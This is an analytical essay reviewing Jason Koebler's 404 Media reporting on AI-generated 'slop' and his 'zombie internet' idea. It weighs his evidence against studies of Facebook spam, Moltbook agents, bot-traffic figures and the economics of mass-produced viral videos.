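# Jason Koebler's essays on AI slop and the "zombie internet"

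## Who Jason Koebler is and what the essays are about

Jason Koebler is a technology journalist who has reported on AI-generated material on social media since December 2023. His essays build on that reporting to examine what the material does to the internet, and they rest on two ideas. He uses "zombie internet" to mean an internet where bots, people and hijacked accounts mix until nobody can tell them apart. He also describes the mass posting of AI-generated material as a brute-force attack on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. The term comes from hacking, where an attacker tries one password after another until one works.

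Koebler writes for 404 Media, a journalist-owned technology news site he founded in 2023 with Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox. His 404 Media author page, *Jason Koebler*, lists more than 600 posts and an earlier job as editor-in-chief of Motherboard, Vice's technology site.

Facebook was an old subject for Koebler. In *Facebook Is the Zombie Internet*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he recalled that Motherboard had published Facebook's confidential instructions to its content moderators in 2018, and that the company had responded by inviting him to its headquarters for two days of meetings. He was sceptical at first, but the meetings persuaded him that moderating the posts of some two billion people was very hard and that the staff were trying. He mostly stopped using the site after that.

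### From carved dogs to "shrimp Jesus"

He came back to it in late 2023 because users of Threads, a text-posting app from Facebook's owner Meta, were pointing out that versions of one AI-generated picture kept going viral on Facebook. The picture shows a man kneeling beside a German Shepherd that he has carved from a log. In other versions, the man has a goatee or the dog is a St. Bernard. Koebler remembers about 50 versions.

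Koebler's first story on the subject, 404 Media's *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images* (December 2023), opens with an AI-generated image of a carved bulldog. It had drawn 1,300 likes and 405 comments, some praising the carver's talent. Another version of the image had more than a million likes. PetaPixel's *This Same Bizarre AI Image Keeps Getting Shared on Facebook* (2023) reported Koebler's finding that the original was a real carving of a German Shepherd by Michael Jones, a professional chainsaw sculptor in Britain.

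While looking for more copies, Koebler found a Facebook group called "Um, isn't that AI?", where a couple of hundred people were documenting such images. One member, a woman in New Zealand, kept a spreadsheet of every version of the dog she had seen and every page that had posted it. She did the same for a house made of bread, which had about 30 versions. She told Koebler that she was very bored and wanted to know what was going on. Because he had looked at so many of these images, Facebook filled his whole feed with them, and he kept reporting on what turned up there.

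By March 2024 the pictures had become much stranger. A series of images fusing Jesus with a crustacean, popularly known as "Shrimp Jesus", brought the subject to people who never opened Facebook. Koebler reported in 404 Media's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* that hundreds of pages were posting such images dozens of times a day. Some of the pages sent visitors to ad-filled websites or scams. The story also included an analysis by Renée DiResta of Stanford and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown, who found that the images they studied had drawn hundreds of millions of interactions and that Facebook was showing them to people who did not follow the pages. The second finding matters more for Koebler's later argument because it showed that Facebook's own software was helping the spam reach viewers.

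### What counts as AI slop

This material is now usually called "AI slop," meaning low-effort content that people mass-produce with generative AI and post in bulk, usually for attention or money. Koebler uses the term in this sense. In 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, he writes more about how the clips are made, in seconds or minutes by accounts that post several times a day, than about how bad they look.

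Other people define slop differently. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied how ordinary users understand the term. They note that people on the forum 4chan were already using "slop" as an insult for lazily made films and other culture by 2010, before the word had anything to do with AI. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a sense covering internet content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". This definition allows for slop made by people and does not mention bulk or money.

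For the study, Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and 7 October 2025. Li labelled each idea in them, looking up linked videos and images where needed, and grouped the labels into themes. Banks then checked the groupings, and the two reworked them together. A post or comment could fall under several themes, so the theme counts add up to more than 516.

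| Theme | Count | What users described |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the material | 305 | Fused bodies, cruelty to animals, senseless plots, falsehoods, machine origin |
| Platforms pushing it | 110 | Repetitive feeds, sites in decline, controls that change nothing, suspicious numbers of likes |
| Resistance | 103 | Blame for creators and executives, blocking and quitting, fears for jobs and children |
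| Entertainment | 80 | Amusement, guilty pleasure, nostalgia for an older internet |

Li and Banks draw on these to define slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". This means AI-made material with built-in flaws that spreads because of how platforms distribute and reward posts. Unusually, the definition also includes disagreement among viewers about the material.

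The posts show this disagreement. In 35 of the items, users objected to the machine origin itself. When they liked the message of an AI-made picture, they wanted a human artist to redraw it. Users expressed enjoyment in another 68 items. One called a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank "high-quality AI slop", which is a contradiction under the dictionary definition. Others argued that whatever they enjoyed could not be slop, and a creator who combined AI output with long hours of handwork rejected the label altogether.

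The study shows the range of meanings better than it shows how common each one is. Searching for the exact phrase "AI slop" picks out people who already use the term, and some of the forums exist to collect bad AI output, so it is no surprise that complaints about defects rank first in the table. If slop means visibly poor material, there should be less of it as image and video generators improve, and Li and Banks expect that some of the defects in their data may fade. But Koebler's argument depends on defining slop as material that is cheap to make and posted in bulk, and better generators will produce more of that and make it harder to spot.

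### How a stranger's post reaches a feed

None of this would matter much if people's feeds showed only posts from the friends and pages they chose to follow. A stranger's picture would appear only when one of those accounts shared it, so a spammer would have to win followers first, which is slow.

A recommendation feed removes that condition. In outline it works like this:

1. The software gathers candidate posts from across the platform, including posts by accounts the user has never come across.
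2. It estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to react to the post or keep watching. The estimate draws on what this user and similar users did before.
3. It puts the candidates with the best scores into the feed.
4. It records what the user does next. A like, a comment, a share or a few extra seconds of viewing is an engagement signal.
5. It uses those signals to choose the user's next posts, and to judge whether more strangers should see the same post.

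Followers help in such a system, but an account can do without them, because a post that does well with its first viewers can reach millions more. Pictures can also spread across languages. Koebler pointed out in his zombie internet essay, which 404 Media published in May 2024, that people don't need to read English, Thai or Urdu to comment on a picture of shrimp Jesus with an emoji.

The change was well under way by then. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had just told investors that the recommendation system supplied about 30 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed, twice the share of a couple of years earlier. In OPB's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here’s why* (2024), a Facebook user named Morris said the site kept suggesting AI-generated pictures to her. The pictures had thousands of comments from people who seemed to think they were real and wished the figures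 in them a happy birthday.

Koebler tested Facebook's recommendations with two new accounts. He used the first to search for AI-generated images, like them and comment on them. Within a few hours, most of the posts Facebook recommended to that account were similar, and he estimated that the share eventually reached 80 percent or more. On the second account, six of the first ten posts were AI-generated spam before he had liked anything. Two accounts run by one reporter are not enough to establish what the average user saw, but they show that a few signals could fill a feed with AI-generated material and that a user with no history could see it immediately.

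Engagement signals are also a crude measure of what people want. A comment mocking a picture counts as engagement, and Li and Banks suggest that resistance and enjoyment may both help slop circulate. They add that platforms treat the signals as authentic even though bots can produce them. The controls meant for unwanted posts did little for the Reddit users in the study. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history and still saw slop.

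This may also explain the 50 wooden dogs. In the Tech Won't Save Us interview, Koebler suggested that Facebook's software demotes pictures it has seen before, so an ordinary stolen photo loses reach over time, but each slightly altered AI version counts as new. He called this a guess, since outsiders cannot inspect the software.

### The essays in order

Six pieces carry most of the argument.

- May 2024: in 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’*, Koebler rejects the "dead internet theory", on which most online activity is bots reacting to bots, and proposes the zombie internet in its place.
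- August 2024: 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* is an investigation that traces the images to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, whom Facebook itself was paying.
- March 2025: 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* sets out the comparison with password guessing, which the site's journalists also presented that month in 404 Media's *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet as We Know It*, a panel at the SXSW festival in Austin.
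- March 2026: in *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet*, which appears in the archive 404 Media's *AI Slop*, Koebler objects that widely cited research on AI and work leaves out the most important thing AI is doing, killing the human internet.
- May 2026: 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* is about the mental effort of constantly judging whether a text, a voice or a picture came from a person.
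- September 2026: Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, turns to AI agents, systems that can act online by themselves, for example by sending email.

Several of these are partly behind a sign-up wall. For instance, visitors must register, for free, to read past the opening of the zombie internet and brute-force essays. In a notice on the August 2024 investigation, 404 Media explains that it writes for real people, not for AI scrapers, bots or a search algorithm.

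The August 2024 investigation is nearly all reporting. It quotes the tutorials that teach creators the trade. According to Willison, in *8 posts tagged “jason-koebler”*, Koebler even bought software that automates Facebook and ran a page of his own, without success. The zombie internet essay combines months of looking through profiles and messaging commenters with an interpretation of what he found. Koebler calls the results "educated guesses", because nobody outside the company can survey a site with billions of users.

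The brute-force essay leans towards argument. Readers can check its view counts, but the claim that slop's intended audience is algorithms is an interpretation of the spammers' purpose. The evidence in the May 2026 essay is largely personal. Koebler turned off a podcast about taxes because the host's script sounded machine-written, and he watched members of a 30-year-old baseball forum paste chatbot answers into their arguments. He also cites a Pew poll in which most people doubted that they could tell AI-made work from human work.

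The essay on agents starts with emails that 404 Media received. One, from late August 2026, came from a sender that claimed to be an AI agent called "Kudzu", running on a laptop under orders to earn money. The sender said the owner had spent $147.17 on computing and the agent had earned nothing. Koebler can report that the email arrived, but it is harder to establish whether a person helped write it, and he describes such messages only as "purporting" to come from agents.

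## What Koebler means by the zombie internet

The dead internet theory, which holds that most online activity is bots reacting to bots, is older than Koebler's reporting. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) traces it to internet forums of the 2010s and notes that people often dismissed it as a fringe conspiracy theory. Koebler described two versions of it in May 2024 on The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast. In the extreme version, nobody can be sure that anyone else online is real. In the milder one, so much activity is automated that large parts of the internet consist of software writing for other software in order to rank well on Google, Reddit or a social network.

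Koebler accepts the milder version of the dead internet theory. But it bothered him that people said "dead internet" whenever anything AI-generated went viral, and that the phrase, when applied to Facebook, left out the people using the site. In his 404 Media essay that month, he proposed "zombie internet" for a site where bots and humans mix with "accounts that were once humans but aren't anymore", and where little social connection remains.

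Koebler uses "zombie internet" to describe a mix of human and bot activity. He was arguing against the idea of a "dead internet," in which bots engage with bots. The essay ends with a long list of what happens on Facebook, which includes bots talking to bots, but also humans talking to bots, humans talking to nobody without knowing it, and humans worried that the other humans they are talking to are bots.

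### The deck and the amens

Koebler's evidence comes from his own Facebook account, which he has had since 2005, and from two burner accounts whose feeds quickly filled with AI-generated pictures. He sorted the pictures into "realistic" and "bizarre" and found different commenters under each kind.

Koebler's main example of a realistic picture is a wooden deck attached to a house. Someone took a photograph that a home-improvement site had published in 2013 and ran it through an image generator, which garbled some text and bent the siding. A page called DIY & Crafts posted the result, which drew 1,800 likes and 713 comments. People argued about whether the deck was safe. One said that "the middle beam is a goner", others explained how to size the joists, and another advised hiring a real carpenter. Koebler looked at the commenters' profiles and found family photographs, birthday parties, a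 funeral and political opinions. Many of the commenters said they were contractors or carpenters.

This is good evidence that real people took an AI-altered picture for a real deck. Koebler picked the picture at random from one of thousands of such pages, so it can't show how often this happens. The example also doesn't fit well with part of his definition, because the commenters were answering each other, much as they would have under a real photograph, so the thread had some social connection. It fits his other complaint better, since people were spending their time on the safety of a deck that did not exist.

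Under one bizarre picture, of Jesus as an amputee in an Uncle Sam hat, accounts wrote "Amen" or "Happy birthday" or left a row of emojis. Only one commenter, who wrote "Same old AI garbage," struck Koebler as definitely a human still in control of their account. Most of the profiles he opened showed no recent public activity, or only memes and AI content reshared without comment. In Facebook groups, where visitors can look up a member's earlier comments, he regularly found accounts repeating the same comment under every image.

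### What silence can prove

Koebler then messaged about 300 of these commenters over several months, about 20 at a time because Facebook blocked him for hours after each batch. He got four responses. One person sent a thumbs-up and then withdrew it, one wrote "your welcome", and one wrote "ok". The fourth wrote, "Hi Jason. This is my account and this is not fake," but did not answer his follow-up questions.

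How much this proves depends on how many real people would have answered. Assuming all four responses came from humans, the 300 would include about eight real people if half of real people reply to such a message, or about 80 if only one in 20 do. For comparison, Koebler says he usually gets a response when he contacts sources on Facebook, and that all five people he had just messaged about AI spam on LinkedIn wrote back. But those five were posting the spam, on a different site, and sources often have a reason to talk to a journalist. Many of the Facebook commenters had profiles placing them in Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and other countries where a stranger's message in English might well go unanswered. A better comparison would have been to send the same message to 300 people who had commented on pictures like the deck.

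The silence, the repeated comments and the empty profiles together make a reasonable case that many of the accounts were automated. The silence alone is weak evidence, because hijacked accounts and people who ignore strangers might not reply either.

Khan Schoolcraft, a moderator of the "Um, isn't that AI?" group, went further than Koebler, arguing that a "supermajority" of the engagement on viral AI pages was as artificial as the pictures. Schoolcraft compared warning the commenters to "yelling into an empty room full of a thousand identical brick walls". The estimate was based on long experience of the pages, not a count. Koebler largely agreed about the bizarre pictures and was willing to assume that bots produced most of the activity around AI spam, but he replied that the spam still reached real people's feeds. A high share of bots would therefore not refute his idea of the zombie internet,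 provided that real people were still involved.

On his blog in July 2024, the programmer Simon Willison called the essay "superb" investigative reporting. He had been wondering how much of the reaction to shrimp Jesus came from humans.

### Were the accounts hijacked?

The hijacked accounts give the zombie internet its name, but the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence for bots. Koebler found profiles with years of ordinary posts that suddenly went quiet or switched to memes and AI content. He also found accounts that seemed to have two users. One woman wrote about her job and family only in Greenlandic but commented on AI spam only in English. Another account posted in Greek and commented in Spanish. On Tech Won't Save Us, he described people who shared pictures of real relatives and chatted about weddings, but also wrote "amen" under, as he put it, 900 AI-generated images. He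 suspected somebody had hijacked these accounts, perhaps without the owners noticing.

Koebler rightly calls this "my theory", since none of the owners confirmed that anyone else was using their account. Some may have written the comments themselves. A Greenlandic speaker may use English under an English caption, and a devout person may write "amen" under every picture of Jesus that Facebook shows them. The Greek account that commented in Spanish is harder to explain this way.

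Koebler showed that people steal Facebook pages and use them to post slop. Stephan Mellul, a booking agent for metal bands, told him that someone had stolen his company's page, which then switched to AI content under the name Life Nature. A dog rescue in California also lost its page to AI spammers, and Facebook returned it after Koebler asked the company about it. It is plausible that people also steal the personal accounts that comment on slop, but this is an inference.

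### The wider term of 2026

Two years later, Koebler extended the term well beyond Facebook. His May 2026 404 Media essay, in a passage Willison quoted with approval, includes in the zombie internet people who create AI agents and tell them to interact with people, and people who use AI to talk to others who may or may not be using it themselves. It also includes automated YouTube channels, AI summaries sold as the books they summarise, and Reddit threads where people give heartfelt advice to an account run by a marketing firm. The passage does not mention hijacked accounts.

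The essay also gives examples of the constant checking that wears Koebler out. On the baseball forum, one member said an injured player would need 10 to 18 months to recover, then admitted when challenged that the figure came from an AI. Friends send him texts from people they have started dating and wonder if ChatGPT wrote them. He has also begun to doubt his own writing. He recalls typing a sentence in the "it's not just x, it's y" form, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. He panicked, deleted it, and could not say whether he had always written like that.

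*We Are All Swimming in A.I. Murk*, a response on the blog Pixel Envy, agrees that Koebler captured a feeling of "constant high alert", but says more caution might be partly good. This wariness also hurts people whose work is real. When Koebler asked his Facebook friends in 2024 for examples of AI spam, he guessed that a third of those who responded sent something genuine, including videos of art students showing their own paintings.

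For wider support, he cites a poll and an experiment. The poll, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It found that 76% thought it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, but 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could. People were more confident in another poll, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, which surveyed 1,509 US adults about seven weeks later. In that poll, 57% were at least somewhat confident and 34% were not. Both polls measured people's opinions of their own ability, which may be wrong.

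The research is from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, who ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing. People gave lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written a piece or helped with it, even if the words were identical, because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and nothing the researchers tried reliably removed it. Koebler quotes their phrase "stubbornly difficult to mitigate", which the abstract qualifies with "at least at this time". The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024.

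Both sources show that people care about who made what they read, but neither measures the mental effort that Koebler complains of. The researchers in the experiment told participants about the AI, so they did not have to work it out. Testing his claim would require comparing how quickly people read, or how much they remember, when they suspect AI and when they don't.

Another problem with the wider term is that it seems to cover everything. Koebler's 2024 and 2026 lists both include "people talking to people". If an ordinary conversation between two people is part of the zombie internet, it is hard to say what the term excludes. The Reddit example doesn't require AI, since marketing firms could pose as strangers long before chatbots existed.

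I think the term has a definite meaning only if it describes a place rather than a post. A forum belongs to the zombie internet when its users can't tell from ordinary reading which of these exchanges they are having. Even when two people are talking there, each has reason to doubt that the other is a person. On this reading, the need to check is part of the definition. It would also explain why Koebler could separate the carpenters from the "amen" accounts in 2024, because he spent hours on their profiles, which ordinary users do not.

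### Rival definitions and three test cases

AI agents had changed the question by the time of Koebler's September 2026 essay. He argues there that AI used to stay inside a chat window, but people now give it access to their email, accounts and money. Besides the message from Kudzu, 404 Media had heard from a supposed AI-run record label and from an agent offering a $399 "audit" of which AI crawlers the site blocks.

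Other writers had meanwhile given "zombie internet" a different meaning. In Fast Company Middle East's *The ‘zombie internet’ has arrived*, Michael Grothaus quotes the podcast host John Coogan, who in February 2026 described the zombie internet's AI agents as "sort of dead, but alive enough to move around". Grothaus distinguishes the human internet, where people write for people, from what he calls the dead internet, where AI writes for people, and the zombie internet, where AI agents write for other agents.

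Grothaus nearly swaps the two terms. His zombie internet is close to what Koebler and most others call the dead internet, and his dead internet includes much of the Facebook slop that Koebler called zombie. Grothaus also recalls an older usage. In 2005, security writers called a computer a zombie when an intruder had taken it over to send spam. Koebler's hijacked accounts are closer to that usage than the agents are, because the accounts also had an owner before someone else took control.

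Grothaus's only definite example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and now belongs to Meta. The table shows how each definition applies to Moltbook, the deck and Kudzu's email.

| Definition | The deck | Kudzu's email | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead internet theory: bots reacting to bots | No, real people argued | No, journalists read it | Partly, since people steer many agents |
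| Koebler, May 2024: bots, people and hijacked accounts | Yes | Doubtful, as it was an openly "automated" email | Partly, since bots and people mix |
| Koebler, May 2026: adds people using AI on other people | Yes | Yes, if the sender's account is true | Yes, Koebler names it |
| Coogan: half-dead agents that move around | No, there was no agent | Yes | Yes |
| Grothaus: agents writing for agents | No, AI made it for people | No, AI wrote it for people | By design, but doubtful in practice |

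Moltbook is the hardest case because its agents were less independent than they looked. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* used the company's AI detector to class 117 posts in a sample as AI-generated, seven as mixed and eight as human. The eight human posts drew about 42% of the comments. The median human post had 18 comments, compared with six for the median AI post.

That gap in the medians is too small to produce a 42% share. If every post had drawn the median number of comments for its type, the eight human posts would have had about 17% of the comments, so a few busy threads probably account for much of the result. GPTZero acknowledges that such threads can skew the totals, that it collected the posts only once, and that a detector can't prove who wrote something.

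Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts instead of their wording to judge whether agents were acting autonomously. Moltbook's agents normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly evenly, while human intervention makes the timing less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between.

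Irregular posting can have other causes, such as unreliable hosting, and Li found no link between timing and promotional or similar wording. But after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running them. Li also reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and that 404 Media had found a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai: "Humans are involved at every step of the process."

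So the one firm example of Grothaus's zombie internet fits his definition poorly, and fits Koebler's mixture of bots and people better. It also reverses Koebler's original worry about Facebook in 2024, which was that bots might be passing for people. On Moltbook people passed for bots, and nobody at 404 Media could be sure that a person hadn't done the same with Kudzu. The subject line of Kudzu's email was an objection to 404 Media's view that there is "no way to know if an agent acted autonomously".

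### Why bot traffic is a different measure

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken humans online, which seemed to confirm the dead internet theory. Osmonbekov gives the bots' share as 57.5% of webpage requests and writes that the theory has become "a measurable fact".

According to Cloudflare's *Glossary*, the company scores each request that reaches its network, treating a score of 1 to 29 as probably a bot and 30 or more as probably a human. By default the chart covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure, and leaves out images, scripts and the API calls through which programs exchange data. This choice greatly affects the bot share. Using Cloudflare's data for all web requests, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts it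 at 35.5% for July to September 2026.

Under either count, a request means only that a computer asked for a file. Search engines request files to index pages, and AI companies request them to collect training data. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that collecting training data accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could identify by purpose in June. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Cloudflare could then record a burst of bot traffic that came from a real person's question and involved no fake people.

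The figure also leaves out much of what Koebler describes. The carpenters arguing about the deck would count as human traffic, and so would a forum member who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT. A forum could fill up with such answers without raising Cloudflare's bot share.

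## The argument that AI slop is a brute-force attack on algorithms

Counting bots says little about which posts people end up seeing. Koebler took up that question in his March 2025 essay for 404 Media, which compares the mass posting of slop to guessing a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. He calls such attacks inefficient but effective. His argument rests on five premises:

1. A new attempt costs almost nothing.
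2. Ranking software rewards engagement signals.
3. Failures carry no penalty. The maker loses a few minutes and posts something else.
4. Spammers can copy a success at once.
5. Spammers adapt faster than human creators, so when a platform changes its algorithm they soon find the new weakness.

Koebler concludes that the "intended 'audience'" of slop is social media and search algorithms, not human beings, and that human-made work is "getting almost entirely drowned out" by the amount of AI material. The makers' own words are good evidence about their intended audience, and outsiders can try to check the second claim by counting what appears in feeds.

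### The reel, the emails and the handbook

The essay opens with a reel in which a bizarre creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then a "nightmare giraffe". The reel had 362 million views, which Koebler estimates is tens of times the total for everything 404 Media has ever published. *AI Videos Have Broken Instagram and TikTok's Algorithms*, by Pastor and Alfaro, describes a similar creature in a mall, half spider and half man, but gives the video 3.5 million views. This may be a different clip or another copy of the same one. By either count, a cheaply made clip can draw millions of views, but the counts don't indicate how many clips failed first.

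The best evidence of what slop makers intend comes from the marketing emails that Daniel Bitton, a 17-year-old, sent Koebler every day. Bitton writes that other people spend five or six hours on one "perfect" video, while he and his associates make eight to ten YouTube Shorts in under 30 minutes, with AI doing 90% of the work. Once something goes viral, they can replicate it "over and over". His account supports the premises that attempts take little effort and that successes can be copied, and it is why Koebler calls brute force the spammers' "stated strategy". But Bitton was promoting his own formula, so he had a reason to exaggerate, and in the emails Koebler quotes he doesn't say how many of his Shorts failed.

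The speed is plausible. 404 Media's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich By Exploiting Disasters and Misery* describes a guide, sold by a Russian maker of AI videos, that includes an iPhone screen recording of the process from prompt to upload, which takes seven minutes.

A former Meta employee who worked on content policy told Koebler that anyone who can post at scale can also "exploit weaknesses at scale". This is an informed opinion, offered without figures.

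Koebler contrasts slop makers with the YouTube star MrBeast, whose employee handbook leaked. MrBeast writes that he spent about five years studying what goes viral. He tells his staff to watch how often people click on a video, how long they watch on average, and what percentage of it they watch. A flop wastes a lot of money and effort, so he needs a good idea of what will work before he makes a video, while a slop maker can find out by posting.

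The comparison also weakens one part of the argument. Designing for the algorithm can't be what makes slop different, because MrBeast does it too, and Koebler acknowledges that many human creators do. The larger difference between MrBeast and Bitton is how much each loses when a video fails.

### What a hundred cheap attempts are worth

An illustration shows why that cost matters. It uses Bitton's fastest rate, but the chance of success is an assumption. At ten clips per half hour, five hours yield 100 clips, in roughly the time he says others spend on a single video. Suppose that each clip has a 0.5% chance of becoming a hit, and that one clip's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61%. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

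1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

A creator who spent the same five hours on one carefully made video would need a 39% chance of a hit to match that.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each clip has a 0.1% chance, the chance of a hit from 100 clips falls to about 10%. If each clip takes seven minutes, as in the Russian maker's recording, five hours yield only 42 clips, and the chance of a hit at the original 0.5% is about 19%. The clips may not be independent either, since a hundred videos made with one formula could all bore viewers for the same reason, in which case the later ones add little. The calculation also leaves out that a maker can improve the odds by noticing which clips do slightly better.

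### How a feed differs from a PIN

The comparison with a PIN doesn't fit that kind of learning. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and the right one stays the same while the attacker guesses. Software that tries them in order will find it, after about 5,000 guesses on average, unless it is locked out. The attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong.

A feed has no fixed list of options to try and no guarantee that one will eventually work. Tastes change, platforms adjust their software, and viewers may tire of a format because so many people have copied it. But a failed video is more informative than a failed PIN. If one clip gets 300 views and another gets 30,000, the maker knows which to imitate, even if neither went viral.

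The practice is therefore closer to adaptive search, in which the results of earlier attempts guide later ones. Koebler himself says spammers tailor their clips to whatever is doing well at the time, which fits adaptive search better than it fits his brute-force analogy.

The difference also affects what might stop spammers. A phone defeats PIN guessing by locking after a few wrong tries. Similarly, a platform could limit how often an account posts, or show its next video to fewer strangers after a long run of failures. Failures would then carry a penalty, contrary to Koebler's third premise. But spammers could open more accounts, and a posting limit would barely affect someone who posts one well-chosen imitation a day.

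### Whether people are the audience

Much of the feedback in this search comes from people, even allowing for bots. An AI-generated spider in a mall, for example, has to startle someone before the software can record a reaction. This is a problem for Koebler's claim that people are not the intended audience.

Koebler discussed such reactions a week later in a follow-up essay, which the blog Pixel Envy quotes in *You Are Just a Guest on Meta's A.I.-Filled Platforms*. He writes that these posts are meant to make people linger in disbelief, leave a horrified comment or send the post to a friend. The algorithm counts all three responses in the post's favour, but Koebler says they are "decidedly not signals that the average person actually wants to see" such posts.

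The brute-force argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks 362 million views prove that people wanted the video. But people are still part of the audience. Bitton writes in emails about "feeding the algorithm", but also about viewers who are hungry for short videos and follow predictable patterns. It would be more accurate to say that slop makers design for people's reactions and have little reason to care whether people are glad they watched. That would also be true of a lot of clickbait written by hand.

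Some makers say they do care about the work. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, runs a YouTube channel about an animated kitten and his muscular father. In Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025), Garilao calls making these videos creative and fun. Adam Bumas of the newsletter Garbage Day says one of them, in which the father is stuck in a pool of slime, exists "purely to be engaged with". Both could be right. When commenters call his work slop, Garilao now replies with a heart and thanks them for the engagement.

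His pace is a bigger problem for the brute-force argument than his motives. He makes one or two clips a day and spends one or two hours on each, so in five hours he could finish at most five, compared with Bitton's 100. Yet his videos have drawn nearly 500 million views. He found a format that worked and kept repeating it. His best month came after he added "Italian brainrot" characters, a popular group of absurd AI-generated figures that includes a shark in Nike shoes.

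Fabian Mosele, an Italian animator who works with AI professionally, also did well with these characters. Mosele told Fortune (2025) that a video of the characters at an underground rave drew about a million views overnight, and it later passed 70 million.

Some of the largest slop channels also have fewer videos than one might expect. For its *AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing looked at the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country in October 2025. A South Korean channel called Three Minutes Wisdom had 2.02 billion views and 140 videos, an average of about 14 million views per video. India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and just over 500 videos, or about four million views per video.

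Because Kapwing started from trending channels, its sample was skewed toward successful ones. Their owners may have deleted unsuccessful videos or abandoned other channels. Still, these figures suggest that brute force describes slop makers as a group better than it describes the most successful ones. If thousands of people each try a few formats, some will do very well even if nobody posts thousands of clips.

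### Content farms before AI

The computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro makes a broader objection, which Belshaw quoted at length and endorsed in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* in June 2026. Horta Ribeiro points out that short-video sites were full of low-effort material before generative AI. Some channels had a mechanical voice read Reddit stories over footage of the mobile game Subway Surfers, while others retold old films in 12 parts or crushed things in a hydraulic press. He also objects to defining slop by how little effort it takes, since phone cameras, filters and automatic captions made decent-looking videos easier to produce, and people don't usually call those videos slop.

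Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* argues that new media tools have produced large amounts of rubbish for centuries, that audiences adapted, and that some of the excess led to art.

Koebler's argument requires only that attempts have become much cheaper, not that AI invented content farming. Horta Ribeiro accepts that AI changed the incentives in a way that matters. He objects mainly to the term, which he says "collapses too many different phenomena into a single sneer". He has a point, since the same word covers both Bitton's three-minute Shorts and Garilao's kitten.

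Horta Ribeiro also argues that popular videos depend on a close understanding of what people are watching, and says he was humbled when he tried to make some himself. The Facebook page Koebler ran with automation software also failed. One failed page proves little, because most attempts would fail even if the brute-force argument were right. But the 0.5% chance assumed in the illustration above depends on skill. Someone with a good sense of the audience might have a 5% chance with each clip and be almost certain of a hit in 100 tries. A novice with a 0.005% chance per clip would have about one chance in 200 of a hit over the same number of tries.

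### How much human work is drowned out

The essay is 404 Media's fullest statement of the idea. Koebler wrote in it that he saw almost nothing real on Instagram Reels any more. His feed was a poor guide to other people's because he had been looking at slop for work for more than a year.

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, avoided that problem by using search results. In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, and two people independently judged the top 30 results. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, 183 of 720 in the first round and 161 of 690 ten days later. On Instagram they found only 13 different AI posts.

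The TikTok average combines hashtags with very different results. More than half of the results for one pope hashtag in Poland contained AI imagery in the second round, while the Spanish #papa produced none, perhaps because it also brings up posts about fathers. The researchers had chosen topics partly because AI images of them had already gone viral, which may have raised the total.

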